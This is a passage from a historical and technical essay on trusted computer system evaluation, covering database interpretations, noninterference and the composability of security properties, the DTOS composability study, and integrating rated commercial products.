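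He illustrated the point with two operating systems and two databases. OS-A has a single all-or-nothing privilege, so any trusted subject can reach the operating system's own data. OS-B can limit a program's exemption from the rule against writing down to individual files. DBMS-A runs entirely as one trusted subject. DBMS-B runs as a set of untrusted processes, one at each level, with a small trusted process that ensures each transaction takes effect at every level or at none.

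Sandhu ranked the combinations by how much analysis of the whole they should need, from most to least:

| Rank | Database | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DBMS-A | OS-A |
| 2 | DBMS-B | OS-A |
| 3 | DBMS-A | OS-B |
| 4 | DBMS-B | OS-B |

He expected the effort to differ by a factor of about ten between the first and the last. He also wanted the Orange Book to add criteria for judging which operating systems were suitable hosts for trusted databases, because an operating system's class did not directly indicate this.

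The top and bottom of the ranking are convincing, but the middle is questionable. Sandhu compared the operating systems by how much penetration testing they would need and the databases by how much covert channel analysis they would need, then combined the two comparisons in one list. DBMS-B on OS-A puts the operating system at greater risk because its trusted process could overwrite anything, whereas DBMS-A on OS-B puts the database's contents at greater risk because the whole database program handles data at every level. The fine-grained privileges of OS-B do not help much if DBMS-A needs exemptions for all the files that matter.

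The best reply to Sandhu is that the Center had refused only a general guarantee. Under its rules, the developers of DBMS-B on OS-B could still show that their exemption was narrow and get most of the reduction in work he expected. But they would need evidence about both products, and some of it would belong to the other firm. Sandhu's examples give good reasons to expect less work in some cases, but they do not identify a case in which evaluators could skip the joint analysis. He acknowledged that he had reached no definite conclusions and offered his ideas as directions for research.

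### Balanced assurance

Even when the operating system fully confines the database, it is unclear whether the database needs evidence as strong as the operating system's. SeaView's developers, who had to produce an A1 database, proposed *balanced assurance*, under which A1 methods would apply to the part that enforced mandatory control, and the parts that enforced other rules would need only the equivalent of C2.

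The main argument for evaluation by parts is that a confined database cannot move information across levels, whatever mistakes it contains. Doshi and colleagues considered this argument sound, provided the mandatory mechanism is adequate and fully constrains the database.

Many supporters also pointed out that discretionary control is weak however well a company implements it. Suppose a clerk who may read the employee records runs a program written by a colleague. The program secretly copies the records into a new table and gives the colleague permission to read it. The system allows every step because the program runs with the clerk's privileges. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown in 1976 that, for many systems of this kind, no general procedure can determine whether a user could eventually obtain a particular permission. The supporters concluded that assurance beyond C2 was unnecessary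 for discretionary controls.

This second argument is much weaker. The colleague in the example needs the clerk to run his program, but if the database checks permissions incorrectly, he can read the records without anyone's help. Better assurance makes that error less likely, though it does not address the hidden code. Doshi and colleagues drew a related distinction, taken from European evaluation criteria, between whether a policy is effective in use and whether a product implements it correctly.

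The Center also considered how to rate a C2 database on a B3 operating system. Calling the combination C2 would be inaccurate and unfair to the operating system's maker, but calling it B3 might also be inaccurate and would make the rating ambiguous. The Center decided that such a system needed a fuller description than a single class, and that it could be B3 only if the database also met all the assurance and architectural requirements of B3.

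Under this decision, the Center still allowed a single rating for a TCB composed of layers when every layer met the requirements of the class. Doshi and colleagues overstated the decision when they reported it as a refusal to rate any layered TCB, but they were right that the Center had treated networks differently. Under the TNI, a file server with only C2 assurance could belong to an A1 network as long as it had the access control features of B3. The Center had therefore accepted a form of balanced assurance for networks in 1987 and declined to adopt it for databases in 1991.

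The later position gives an accreditor more useful information, since a single B3 rating would conceal the weaker control over individual records.

### The companion volumes and the rated products

In May 1996, the National Computer Security Center issued five companion volumes to the TDI. They covered problems that were still research topics in 1991, and Doshi and colleagues stressed that they contained no evaluation criteria. The first covers inference and aggregation, in which users deduce sensitive facts from data they are allowed to see or assemble them from harmless pieces. The second covers the rules that keep a database consistent when its records have different security levels. The third covers polyinstantiation, in which a database keeps several versions of a record at different levels, and the fourth covers auditing.

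The fifth, by Doshi and colleagues, examines why it was so hard to build a database with discretionary controls at class B2 or above. Most commercial databases use SQL, the standard query language, and the program that interprets SQL also enforces the access rules, so it belongs to the TCB. This interpreter is usually too large and tangled for B2 and virtually impossible to fit within B3, which requires a small, simple TCB.

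Much of the difficulty comes from *views*, which are stored queries that show users part of the data. A personnel office might give managers a view that omits the salary column. To be sure that managers never see a salary, evaluators must trust the program that interprets the view.

Doshi and colleagues described several ways to reduce the amount of trusted code. The ASD_Views project allowed only simple views, each drawn from one table, so that a small program could interpret them. J. Wilson proposed letting a large, untrusted program find the records quickly and having a smaller, trusted one check that each record satisfied the query. The check would catch wrong records but would not stop the untrusted program from signalling through its choice among correct ones. Doshi and colleagues therefore doubted that the method could support mandatory control in a high-assurance database.

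A third approach protects the definition of a view but makes no claim about its results, so evaluators establish who may use the view but not whether it shows the right data. Doshi and colleagues reported that Oracle and Informix had taken this approach in their evaluated products, both of which had B1 ratings by 1996.

A B1 rating alone does not show whether the operating system confines a database or trusts it with data at several levels, because evaluators could rate either design by examining the whole TCB. The ratings of these two products also did not cover everything their customers might use for security. If a personnel office gave its managers a view without salaries, the rating supported the claim that only managers could open the view, but not the claim that the view left out salaries.

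## Security properties that survive combination and those that do not

The Interpretations dealt mainly with access, but a Trojan horse can leak a Secret file through the lengths of encrypted messages without making a forbidden access. Theorists therefore wanted a definition of security that covered every route information might take. In the late 1980s they found that a system can fail such a definition even if all its parts satisfy it.

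### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed the standard definition, *noninterference*, in 1982. They treated a system as a machine that takes commands from users and returns outputs to them. Users who handle secrets are called *high* and the rest *low*. The high users do not interfere with the low users if the low users would see the same outputs had the high users given no commands.

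More formally, let w be a sequence of commands, let purge(w) be the same sequence with every high command deleted, and let low(w) be the outputs that low users see when the system runs w. Noninterference requires that, for every w,

low(w) = low(purge(w))

UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that stores one high bit and one low bit, both starting at 0. A high user, Heidi, gives a command to flip, and then a low user, Lucy, gives the same command. In one version of the machine, every command acts on both bits. The low bit goes to 1 and back to 0, so Lucy reads 0. If we delete Heidi's command, Lucy reads 1, so Heidi interferes with her. In another version, each user's commands act only on that user's bit, and Lucy reads 1 with or without Heidi's command.

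The definition is strict. *Lecture #16* (Bishop, 2009) gives a variation in which the machine displays both bits at the start and after every command, whoever gave it. Heidi gives two commands and a low user gives four. The low user sees 0001111 on her side of the display, but would have seen 00111 without Heidi's commands. The machine fails the definition because the extra digits show how many commands Heidi gave, though not what they were.

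The definition of noninterference does not mention files, labels or monitors, so it also applies to covert channels, provided the system model includes everything a low user can observe. If the model has no clock, for example, the analysis will not find timing leaks.

### Systems with more than one possible outcome

Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the commands determine the outputs. In a real system, the outputs may also depend on interrupts, scheduling and network delays. The same commands may then give a low user different results on two runs, so a difference between low(w) and low(purge(w)) may be due to chance.

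Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates proposed a version for such systems called *generalized noninterference*. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, states it in terms of *traces*, which are records of all inputs and outputs in one possible execution. A system satisfies the property if, for any two of its traces s and t, it also has a trace that combines the high inputs of s with the low inputs and outputs of t. The high outputs in this third trace may differ from those in both s and t. Whatever a low user sees is therefore compatible with anything the high users might have entered.

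The property is *possibilistic*, meaning that it depends on which events are possible and not on how likely they are. This is a serious weakness. Bishop describes a program that shows a low user characters from a secret file, and random characters where the file is blank. Suppose we change the program to also replace an average of one character in every hundred with a random one. Any file could then produce any output, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference, but the low user can still read nearly all of the file. McLean accepted such limits in possibilistic definitions and studied them because they are much simpler than probabilistic ones.

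### Two secure systems that leak when connected

McCullough wrote two conference papers on the problem of connecting systems, *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). His counterexample uses two systems, which Bishop calls cat and dog. Cat receives secret messages from high users, and cat and dog can send secret messages to each other. Each system counts the secret messages it has sent and received. At a random moment, cat sends dog a low-level signal called stop_count. Each system then publishes 0 if its total is even or 1 if it is odd.

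Each system is secure alone. If cat publishes a 1, its total was odd. But cat may send any number of secret messages, so an odd total is possible whether it received an even or an odd number. Dog's outgoing messages hide the number it receives in the same way.

Now connect them, and assume that stop_count arrives before any further secret messages. One possible execution is as follows:

| Event | Cat's total | Dog's total |
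|---|---|---|
| A high user sends cat a secret message | 1 | 0 |
| Cat sends dog a secret message | 2 | 1 |
| Dog sends cat a secret message | 3 | 2 |
| Cat sends dog stop_count | 3 | 2 |
| Both systems publish | 1 (odd) | 0 (even) |

Without the high user's message, both totals would be 2 and both systems would publish 0. In general, if high users send e messages and the two systems exchange s messages with each other, cat's total is e + s and dog's is s. The published digits differ exactly when e is odd. A Trojan horse can therefore leak one bit by sending cat one message for a 1 and none for a 0.

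Each system used its outgoing messages to hide its incoming ones. Once the systems are connected, both rely on the same s messages for this, and a low user can cancel those messages out by comparing the two digits. Encrypting two messages with the same one-time key fails in a similar way.

The leak requires *feedback*, meaning that each system can affect the other. If dog sent its messages to a third system, its total would include messages that cat had not counted, and comparing the digits would reveal nothing about e. McCullough conjectured that noninterference survives when there is no feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee proved it in *The composability of non-interference* (1995). They also showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving the property.

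Even programs without randomness can leak when connected. In another of Bishop's examples, two low programs, Louie and Dewey, each try to send two messages to a high program, Hughie. Each has its own one-message buffer, so it must wait for Hughie to remove its first message before sending the second. After sending both, Louie writes a 0 where anyone can read it, and Dewey writes a 1. Hughie reads a secret bit and removes Louie's message if the bit is 0 or Dewey's if it is 1. Only the program whose message was removed can continue, and the value it writes is the secret bit.

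Hughie has no outputs, and Louie and Dewey have no inputs, so each satisfies noninterference on its own. The leak occurs because a sender can detect when its buffer is full. Officials who allow a one-way link from a low system to a high one need to consider this, since a buffer that empties is a kind of acknowledgement.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, recommended a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, and showed that any collection of restrictive systems forms a restrictive system when connected. A system is restrictive if one can sort its states into groups that meet four conditions:

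1. The system accepts every input in every state.
2. A high input never moves the system into a different group.
3. If two states are in the same group, the same low input takes them to states that are again in one group.
4. If the system can produce an output from one state, then from any other state in that group it can produce a series of outputs with the same low outputs and reach the same group as the first.

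A low user cannot distinguish the states in a group, now or later. Dog does not meet these conditions. One more secret message changes its total from even to odd, so condition 2 puts even and odd totals in the same group. When stop_count arrives, dog must publish 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Condition 3 requires the two resulting states to share a group, and condition 4 requires them to be able to produce the same low output, but they cannot. Cat meets the conditions because it chooses when to stop and can always send one more secret message first.

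To see why restrictiveness survives connection, consider two restrictive systems, A and B. Two states of the combined system are in the same group if A's states share a group and B's states share a group. If A can send B a message from one of these combined states, condition 4 lets A send a series of messages with the same low part from the other. B accepts them all (condition 1). The high messages leave B in its group (condition 2), and the low one has the same effect on B's group in both cases (condition 3). The argument works for one message at a time in either direction, so it still holds when there is feedback.

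A designer who requires restrictiveness must reject some harmless components, such as Dog, which would be safe in many networks. *An effective model for composition of secure systems*, by Shi and Zhang, explains that composable properties generally have this drawback because an evaluator who knows nothing about the other components has to assume the worst about them. A component may therefore lose speed or functions that would have been safe in its actual position. Shi and Zhang proposed weaker requirements that depend on which inputs and outputs stay inside the finished system. Their method works only if the connections form a tree, as in a star-shaped network.

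### One execution or many

Most engineering requirements are easier to combine. In Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's framework, a property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces belongs to the set. "No program run by an uncleared user ever opens a Secret file" is a property of this kind. One trace in which such a program opens a Secret file is enough to show that a system violates it.

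Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a way to combine such properties. Designers state what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings, then show that the components satisfy one another's assumptions. For instance, a packet switch might guarantee to deliver each message only to hosts approved for its label, provided the hosts label messages correctly. Each host might guarantee correct labels, provided the switch does not corrupt the tables where the host looks them up.

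The TDI prohibited this kind of circular argument. It is sound for *safety* properties, which state that something bad never happens, if every component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings satisfy its assumptions. No component can then be the first to fail. The argument is not sound in general for *liveness* properties, which state that something good eventually happens. For example, if two hosts each guarantee to send a message once the other has sent one, both may wait forever.

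The Center's ban on loops was therefore stricter than necessary for rules about access, but it did prevent a real error, because Abadi and Lamport's method requires designers to state every assumption. The two airline reservation systems would still fail, since a guarantee to supply times in Greenwich Mean Time does not satisfy an assumption that the times are local.

Information flow does not fit this framework. Suppose a specification allows a program to show a low user either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. It has four traces:

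| Secret bit | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The output reveals nothing about the secret. A programmer implements the specification by copying the secret bit to the output. Only the first and last traces remain, so the low user can read the secret, even though the specification allows everything the program does.

Engineers call such a step *refinement*, replacing a design with a more definite one that has only some of the original's traces. Refinement preserves every property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but here it made the program insecure. McLean used an example of this kind to prove that possibilistic security is not a property of traces. If it were, the secure specification's four traces would all belong to the permitted set. The leaking program has no other traces, so it would also count as secure.

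The same mistake can easily occur in practice. If an operating system's specification leaves the contents of newly allocated memory undefined, a programmer may leave the previous user's data there. The Orange Book prohibits this by requiring systems to clear storage before reuse.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. Some hyperproperties are easier to preserve than others. MPI-SP's *Noninterference* (2023) defines noninterference for a program with public and secret inputs as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secrets. Two traces are enough to prove a violation, and removing traces cannot create one, so this version survives refinement. An analyst can also check it by combining two copies of the program into one system and verifying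 an ordinary property of the pair.

The drawback of this version is that it forbids any random behaviour that low users can see. It rejects the secure specification above because the output can be 0 or 1 for the same public input. Generalized noninterference accepts that specification, but it depends on certain traces being possible, and a programmer may remove them.

Researchers have since found ways to refine programs safely. Proofs of security-preserving refinement can be considerably more complex than ordinary refinement proofs, so *Verified secure compilation for mixed-sensitivity concurrent programs* presents a method that separates the proof that a compiler preserves a program's meaning from the proof that it preserves the program's security. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan (2010) defined refinement so that a replacement must be acceptable inside any larger program.

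### Which properties survive which connections

McLean compared several possibilistic properties in one framework. The four in this table all survive when two systems merely run side by side. The table shows what happens when one system feeds another and when there is feedback between them.

| Property | Requirement | In a chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible high history can occur with any possible low history | Survives | Survives |
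| Noninference | Deleting all high events from a trace leaves a possible trace | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any possible high inputs can occur with any possible low history | Survives | Depends on the systems |
| Generalized noninference | Deleting the high inputs from a trace, and perhaps changing the high outputs, leaves a possible trace | Survives | Depends on the systems |

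The two properties that survive feedback have drawbacks. Separability is the strongest property in the table, but it does not allow low users to affect high outputs. A system therefore fails separability if it records low users' actions in an audit file and sends the file out on a high channel, even though it leaks nothing to low users. McLean suggested letting high users read the low channels directly instead.

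Noninference is sometimes too weak. Suppose a system always shows a low user a 1 after a high input, and otherwise shows either a 0 or a 1. Deleting the high input from any trace leaves a possible trace, so the system satisfies noninference. But a low user who sees a 0 knows that no high user has entered anything.

McLean also observed that a chain of systems seems to keep a property if every system in it satisfies that property or a stronger one. This resembles the Center's rule that a network takes the lowest class among its components. But the observation applies only to chains, and most computer networks carry traffic in both directions.

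Later theorists looked for conditions on how components are connected as well as on the components themselves. Heiko Mantel, for example, broke possibilistic properties into simpler conditions and worked out when each survives combination. *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*, by Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, describes the trade-off for parallel programs between the strength of each version of noninterference and how severely it restricts the programmer.

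The problem also affects working software tools. Jif, JSFlow and the SPARK Examiner enforce a condition that ignores leaks that occur only because a program stops making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* proves that two programs can each satisfy this condition and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Suppose one program prints 0 if a secret bit is 0 and otherwise hangs, while another prints 1 if the bit is 1 and otherwise hangs. Each program alone leaks the secret only through whether it hangs, which the condition permits, but the two running in parallel print the secret bit.

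### Universal composability in cryptography

Cryptographers have a similar problem when they build one protocol from others. In 2001, Ran Canetti proposed a definition, *universal composability*, that compares a real protocol with an ideal service run by an honest third party. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a bit without revealing it to Bob until later. In the ideal version, she gives the bit to the third party, who tells Bob only that she has committed to one. She cannot then change the bit, and the third party reveals it to Bob when she asks.

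Canetti then uses the term "environment" for any efficient program that supplies the protocol's inputs, reads its outputs and communicates with an attacker. A protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a simulated attacker on the ideal service such that no environment can tell the two situations apart with more than a negligible advantage.

Canetti proved that a larger protocol that uses the ideal service stays secure when designers replace the service with the real protocol, even when many copies run at once. The proof treats the rest of the larger protocol as part of the environment, and the definition already covers every environment. Restrictiveness has a similar advantage because it covers anything the surrounding systems might send.

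This guarantee requires strong assumptions. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that two parties cannot achieve universally composable commitment by exchanging messages alone, and need additional help, such as a random string that both trust. Many of the protocols also rely on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The basic form of the theorem does not allow separate protocols to share secret state, such as a common key.

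The guarantee also covers only what the ideal service protects. An ideal service for private messages usually lets an attacker learn their lengths, because hiding them requires a lot of extra traffic. The Trojan horse could therefore still use message lengths to send signals through a protocol as secure as this service.

### Consequences for the Interpretations

The Center's argument that many monitors form one reference monitor concerns access, which is a safety property. Abadi and Lamport's work supports this reasoning, provided the designers state their assumptions about the labels and identities each monitor receives. The four premises included some of these assumptions, and the requirement for a common labelling protocol added another.

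Evaluators who searched cat and dog separately for covert channels would correctly report that neither leaks. To justify relying on separate results, the Center would have had to require each component to have a composable property such as restrictiveness, or require a new analysis of the connected network. The combination rules in Appendix A require neither, so an engineer could follow them and still build a network with a covert channel that none of its components has.

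The TDI is in a better position. Tinto argued that a confined database can do nothing to the operating system that evaluators could not already have tried. If the operating system is deterministic and satisfies Goguen and Meseguer's definition, his argument also holds for information flow, because the definition covers every possible sequence of commands, including any the database might issue.

His argument is weaker if evaluators rely on a possibilistic property. J. Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson pointed out in 1990 that a high program can choose its inputs after seeing the system's outputs. Suppose a system shows a high program a random bit x, accepts a bit y from it, and shows a low user whether x and y differ. Any y is compatible with what the low user sees, so the system satisfies McLean's version of generalized noninterference. But a Trojan horse can send the low user a 0 by setting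 y equal to x, or a 1 by setting y to the opposite. Evaluators must therefore consider programs that react to the system's outputs as well as fixed sequences of inputs.

### Why Tinto did not mention this work

When Tinto wrote in 1992 that formal analysis of partitioned systems had yet to be pursued, McCullough had been publishing on connected systems for five years. Lack of contact between the two communities only partly explains this. McCullough co-wrote a paper for the 11th National Computer Security Conference in 1988, and the director of the National Computer Security Center helped introduce the proceedings. Shi and Zhang's list of work on composable properties also includes a 1990 paper by Jonathan Millen, who had served on the TNI's working group.

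Tinto cites no papers by McCullough, though he cites one from the 1991 meeting of the IEEE symposium where McCullough had earlier presented his results. Tinto may not have known of those results, or may have thought they answered a different question. McCullough's theorem concerns parts that all satisfy the same property, whereas the parts of a partitioned system do different jobs. The theorem does not show how to divide a policy among parts with different functions or check that together they enforce it.

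The second explanation seems more likely to me, but it does not fully excuse the omission. The theorem applies to any set of connected systems that handle secrets, including those in Tinto's examples, and the counterexample shows that his appeal to intuition can fail. Tinto did warn that composition arguments might be less well founded for requirements other than access control policies. He gave cryptography, non-repudiation and fault tolerance as examples, but not information flow.

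### The DTOS Composability Study

A few years later, the National Security Agency paid for a practical attempt at formal composition. Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Composability Study* (1997) concerned the Distributed Trusted Operating System, a prototype in which a small kernel enforced access decisions made by a separate program, the security server. A customer could change the policy by installing a different security server, and the company wanted this to be possible without verifying the kernel again.

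Fine's *A Framework for Composition* described an early version of the method, which combined Abadi and Lamport's approach with one by Natarajan Shankar. The specification of each component lists its starting states, the changes it may make, the changes it will tolerate from others, and the data that others cannot touch. If every component meets the others' assumptions, any property that one component satisfies also holds for the whole system.

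In Fine's example, the kernel changes a file only after receiving permission, and the security server grants permission only when its policy allows it. He proved each property separately for its own component, then combined them to show that no process changes a file against the policy. The actual kernel was far larger than the one in the example. Its specifications ran to about two hundred pages, and it had more than a hundred separately controlled kinds of access.

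Fine proved his theorem by showing that the combined system's executions are a subset of those that each component's specification allows. This argument is sufficient for properties of single executions. It fails for generalized noninterference for the same reason refinement does, because connecting the components may remove the executions that kept a secret hidden. The method therefore did not solve the problem McCullough had found.

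Fine also warned that the theorem could hold trivially. If one component's assumptions exclude everything another component does, the specification of the combined system may allow almost no activity, and a system that does nothing violates no safety property. He therefore proposed also checking that each component can still do in the combined system what it could do alone.

The final study applied a later version of the framework to seven components: a kernel, a security server and five parts of a cryptographic subsystem. The company used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. With seven components, there are 42 cases in which one might violate another's assumptions. The company could cover the 30 cases that did not involve the kernel with six short theorems because the other components interacted only through the kernel. It also proved that the kernel did not violate the assumptions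 of the other six.

The last six cases, in which the other components had to satisfy the kernel's assumptions, were true by definition because the company had specified the kernel so that the rules for combining components excluded any change the kernel did not tolerate. Fine had warned that this shortcut makes the proof easy but increases the danger of an inconsistent combination.

Secure Computing Corporation considered the method practical for systems with a similar structure, but expected it to take more work where many components share memory. It also found that some properties of a whole system are hard to divide into properties of the parts. In the cryptographic example, it tried to prove that the system always encrypts a client's text correctly, but could do so only by assuming that certain information held by the client is always correct, which it left as a conjecture.

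The company said its method made the whole system easier to reason about, allowed earlier evidence to be reused, and allowed a component to be replaced without analysing everything again. It had demonstrated only the first of these advantages. The other two had been the Center's main reasons for wanting to evaluate components separately.

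## Dividing a design and assembling bought products

In the DTOS study, Secure Computing Corporation wrote the specification of every component it combined. Few buyers have that advantage, and their problem is different, though it is also called composition. A designer who has divided a policy among several parts needs to know whether the finished parts enforce it together, whereas a buyer who already owns the parts needs to know what policy they enforce and whether it is the one he wants.

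Tinto began his 1992 report by describing program offices, the organisations that procure military systems. He wrote that they demand the latest functions and security but have to use products already in their inventory, and that the essential question was what anyone could assert about a mixed set of products combined this way. However, the method he proposed addresses the designer's question of how to divide a design.

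### Decomposing and recomposing a policy

Tinto's method has three steps:

1. Divide the system's policy and functions among its elements, so that each element has a specification derived from the policy.
2. Build each element and evaluate it against its own specification.
3. Determine whether the elements together enforce the original policy.

Tinto insisted on starting with a policy because evaluators cannot judge a mechanism without knowing its purpose. If a buyer's requirements only list features, such as passwords, labels and an audit log, evaluators can confirm that the product has them, but not that it keeps Secret files from uncleared users. Tinto called arguments based on such lists circular, since they go from mechanisms to mechanisms. With a policy, evaluators can ask whether there are enough mechanisms and whether they have the intended effect.

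Tinto's video recorder, carburettor and toaster are meant to show that nobody can ask the same of parts collected without a system in mind. "Composition does not occur by accident!" he wrote. The example supports only the weaker claim that no method works for every collection of parts. None of the three appliances controls access to anything, whereas two rated operating systems each enforce a published policy, and an analyst can often infer something about the pair. Officials who apply the Cascade Condition do this for systems that nobody designed to work together.

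The third step of his method is also harder than it looks, because evaluators must decide whether it is reasonable to claim that the elements together make up the policy, and Tinto gave no test for this. Suppose designers want to keep Secret files from uncleared people. They make a login server responsible for identifying the person at each terminal, and a file server responsible for starting a Secret transfer only if that person has a clearance. Neither specification covers the case where the person logs out during a long transfer and an uncleared colleague logs in. Both servers pass their evaluations, and the colleague receives the rest of the file. The designers made their mistake when they divided the policy, so evaluators will not find it by comparing each server with its specification.

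Tinto thought his method could handle systems of any complexity if designers combined the two Interpretations. In his example of a military command system, a distributed network at the bottom controls which hosts may exchange messages. Each host enforces its own policy on files, and the applications on each host may add further rules. Any layer may consist of cooperating peers. This is a plausible way to organise a large design, but every layer adds another division of the policy that someone has to check.

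### Requirements that do not concern access

Tinto limited his claims to access control, since requirements such as non-repudiation and fault tolerance might not fit the reference monitor at all.

Non-repudiation means that someone who has sent a message cannot later deny it. A monitor decides whether to allow an access now, but non-repudiation depends on whether a signature will convince a third party months later. That depends on who else could have used the signing key and whether anyone kept reliable records. Fault tolerance means that a system keeps working when some of its parts fail. Enforcing access rules does not ensure this, because a monitor that refuses every request breaks no rule but provides no service.

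These requirements can also conflict with the access policy. Marvin Schaefer, who became chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center in 1982, recalled one such conflict in 2004. His memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* mentions demonstrations that popular reliability algorithms generally introduce covert channels that an attacker can use. For example, if a network reroutes traffic whenever a line becomes congested, a Trojan horse can send signals by congesting the line. Designers who assign reliability to one element and confidentiality to another may therefore find that the first meets its specification in a way that undermines the second.

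### What a rating is worth after a change

In July 1994 the Center issued two technical reports for people who had to work with existing products. Joan Fowler and Dan Gamble of Grumman Data Systems, a defence contractor, wrote one of them, *Turning Multiple Evaluated Products Into Trusted Systems* (1994). They observed that bought products never match a system's requirements exactly. Some functions are missing, and several products may supply the same function. The integrator, the firm that assembles the system, therefore often has to change a product's trusted computing base.

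Such a change may invalidate the product's rating if the integrator makes it without understanding, justification and review. Fowler and Gamble did not say that every change voids a rating, and they described four kinds:

- The integrator sets options that the manufacturer provided. This is the easiest kind of change and the one they trusted most.
- The integrator uses the product in an unintended way. For instance, a system that compares labels may run where every user is cleared for everything, so the comparisons no longer protect anything.
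- The integrator writes an extension to supply something the products lack.
- The integrator alters the product's code, which Fowler and Gamble considered a last resort.

They preferred to have the manufacturer make any change, because the manufacturer might then add it to the standard product and take it through the Center's Rating Maintenance Program. This program let manufacturers keep a rating for new releases without a complete re-evaluation. But according to Schaefer, the Center had not agreed on how to apply the program to products rated B2 or higher by the time he left.

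Fowler and Gamble argued that even a changed product is better than an unevaluated one, because evaluators have examined the parts that nobody altered. Their argument holds for the unaltered code, but less often for its properties, because the old evidence no longer establishes a property that also depends on altered code. Fowler and Gamble acknowledged this difficulty when they warned that removing part of a trusted computing base may increase risk because other parts depend on it.

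Two products can also conflict when neither has changed. In one example, one product clears storage just before giving it to a user, and another clears storage just after a user gives it up. Either practice prevents users from reading old data. But if the products share storage, the first may release a block without clearing it, and the second may then give that block, with the previous user's data still in it, to someone else.

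Fowler and Gamble classified conflicts by whether the products have the same policy and the same mechanism for enforcing it:

| Policy | Mechanism | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Duplication, such as having to log in twice |
| Same | Different | Incompatible labels, which a conversion program may be able to translate |
| Different | Same | One machine violates the other's policy without the other detecting it |
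| Different | Different | Possibly no solution without changing a policy or a mechanism |

The third case is probably the most dangerous. Two machines may run the same operating system and exchange access lists without error, even though the group "staff" includes contractors on one machine but not the other. An integrator who checked only that the products were compatible would miss this difference.

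They also claimed that if a system contains two products with reference monitors, one of the monitors will be bypassed at some point. The warning is reasonable when the products are both meant to control the same files. It does not hold if each monitor controls its own objects, as in the arrangements the Center had approved for networks and databases.

Fowler and Gamble called combining products with unequal ratings "another dilemma" and declined to discuss it. An integrator with a C2 database and a B2 operating system therefore had to consult the Interpretations again.

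### Moving an audit log

Fowler and Gamble's main example is an application, such as a mail program or a database, that keeps its own audit log. An administrator chooses which events to record, and the program detects those events and writes them to the log. One function reacts immediately when events pass a threshold, for instance by locking out a user who fails to log in three times and then tries again. Two other functions let administrators search and archive the log.

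The customer wants one log for the whole system and one place to administer it. The integrator does the following:

1. Write an audit manager that sets the recording criteria for every product, and connect it to the application's own administration function.
2. Write a translator that converts each product's records to a common format.
3. Connect the application's event recorder to the translator, and the translator to the system log.
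4. Cut the connection between the event recorder and the application's own log.
5. Disable the three functions that used the old log.

The trusted computing base has gained two functions and three interfaces. The evaluators' work on how the application detects events is still useful because the integrator has not changed that code. Their tests showing that users could not tamper with the old log no longer matter, since nobody uses that log. The integrator has to test the translator, the protection of the new log and the path between them. Someone also has to make sure the new log uses one name for each person, even if the products use several.

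The last step creates a problem that Fowler and Gamble did not mention. They listed the threshold function among those no longer needed, but besides serving the log, it locked out people who were guessing passwords. Unless the integrator provides a replacement, an attacker can keep guessing. If the application had a B3 rating, it would also lose the alerts that B3 requires. An integrator who looked only at the flow of audit records might not notice, because every record would still reach the new log.

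Fowler and Gamble required the integrator to document the effect of removing functions as well as adding them, and this rule should catch the mistake if someone applies it carefully. The integrator's evidence supports certification and accreditation, so the finished system does not receive a class of its own. Fowler and Gamble reported that only the certifier and the accreditor were willing to judge whether this evidence was valid. They also warned that integrating evaluated products and working out the effects might take longer than building a trusted system from scratch.

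### Policies for systems that already exist

The other report, *Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* by Howard Johnson of Information Intelligence Sciences (1994), allows for parts of unequal class. Johnson endorsed Tinto's approach but said he was addressing a different problem, though people often confused the two. He wrote for officials whose command systems had grown piece by piece, with some elements dating from the 1970s. Few of the elements had a rating, and many followed conflicting rules from different services. Officials accepted known deficiencies because corrections were expensive and the systems were needed immediately. In a crisis such as the Gulf War, the mission might take priority over security.

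Johnson divided such a system into *domains of constant policy*, parts that each have a definite boundary and a single operational policy. Together the domains cover the whole system without overlapping. Officials record the lowest and highest classification of a domain's data, the lowest and highest clearance of its users, its categories, whether it already exists, and how thoroughly anyone has examined it. From these facts they derive a risk index and an Orange Book class for that domain alone. The boundary may be a physical gap, encryption, an operating system's controls, or a guard (a device that checks what passes between domains).

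The domains also need rules for what they exchange. A sender must make sure the receiver can interpret and enforce the policy on the data. If the sender trusts the receiver less than the receiver's official approval suggests, it should send less than the approval permits. A receiver may also restrict what it accepts.

Johnson then assessed how connections between domains change the risk. *Inherent risk* is the risk index of a domain in isolation, and *exposed risk* is the increase caused by the other domains. *Contributed risk* is the total increase that one domain may cause in the others, and *solely contributed risk* is the part of that increase that no other domain would have caused.

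In the Center's cascading example, system A has an inherent risk of 2, but the index rises to 3 because A's data could reach Confidential users through system B. A's exposed risk is therefore 1, and B contributes it. If A is also connected to a third system, E, with the same users and data as B, then B and E each have a contributed risk of 1, but neither is the sole contributor. Disconnecting B would not lower A's risk, because A's data could still reach Confidential users through E. Officials can therefore use these figures to see when a single repair would not reduce a system's risk.

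Johnson also noted that dividing a domain in two can reduce the assessed risk and never increases it. If officials divided a single computer with an index of 3 into A and B, the inherent risks would be 2 and 1. But if the two parts exchanged Secret files, A's exposed risk would bring its total back to 3. The division reduces the actual danger only if the boundary restricts what an attacker can send across it.

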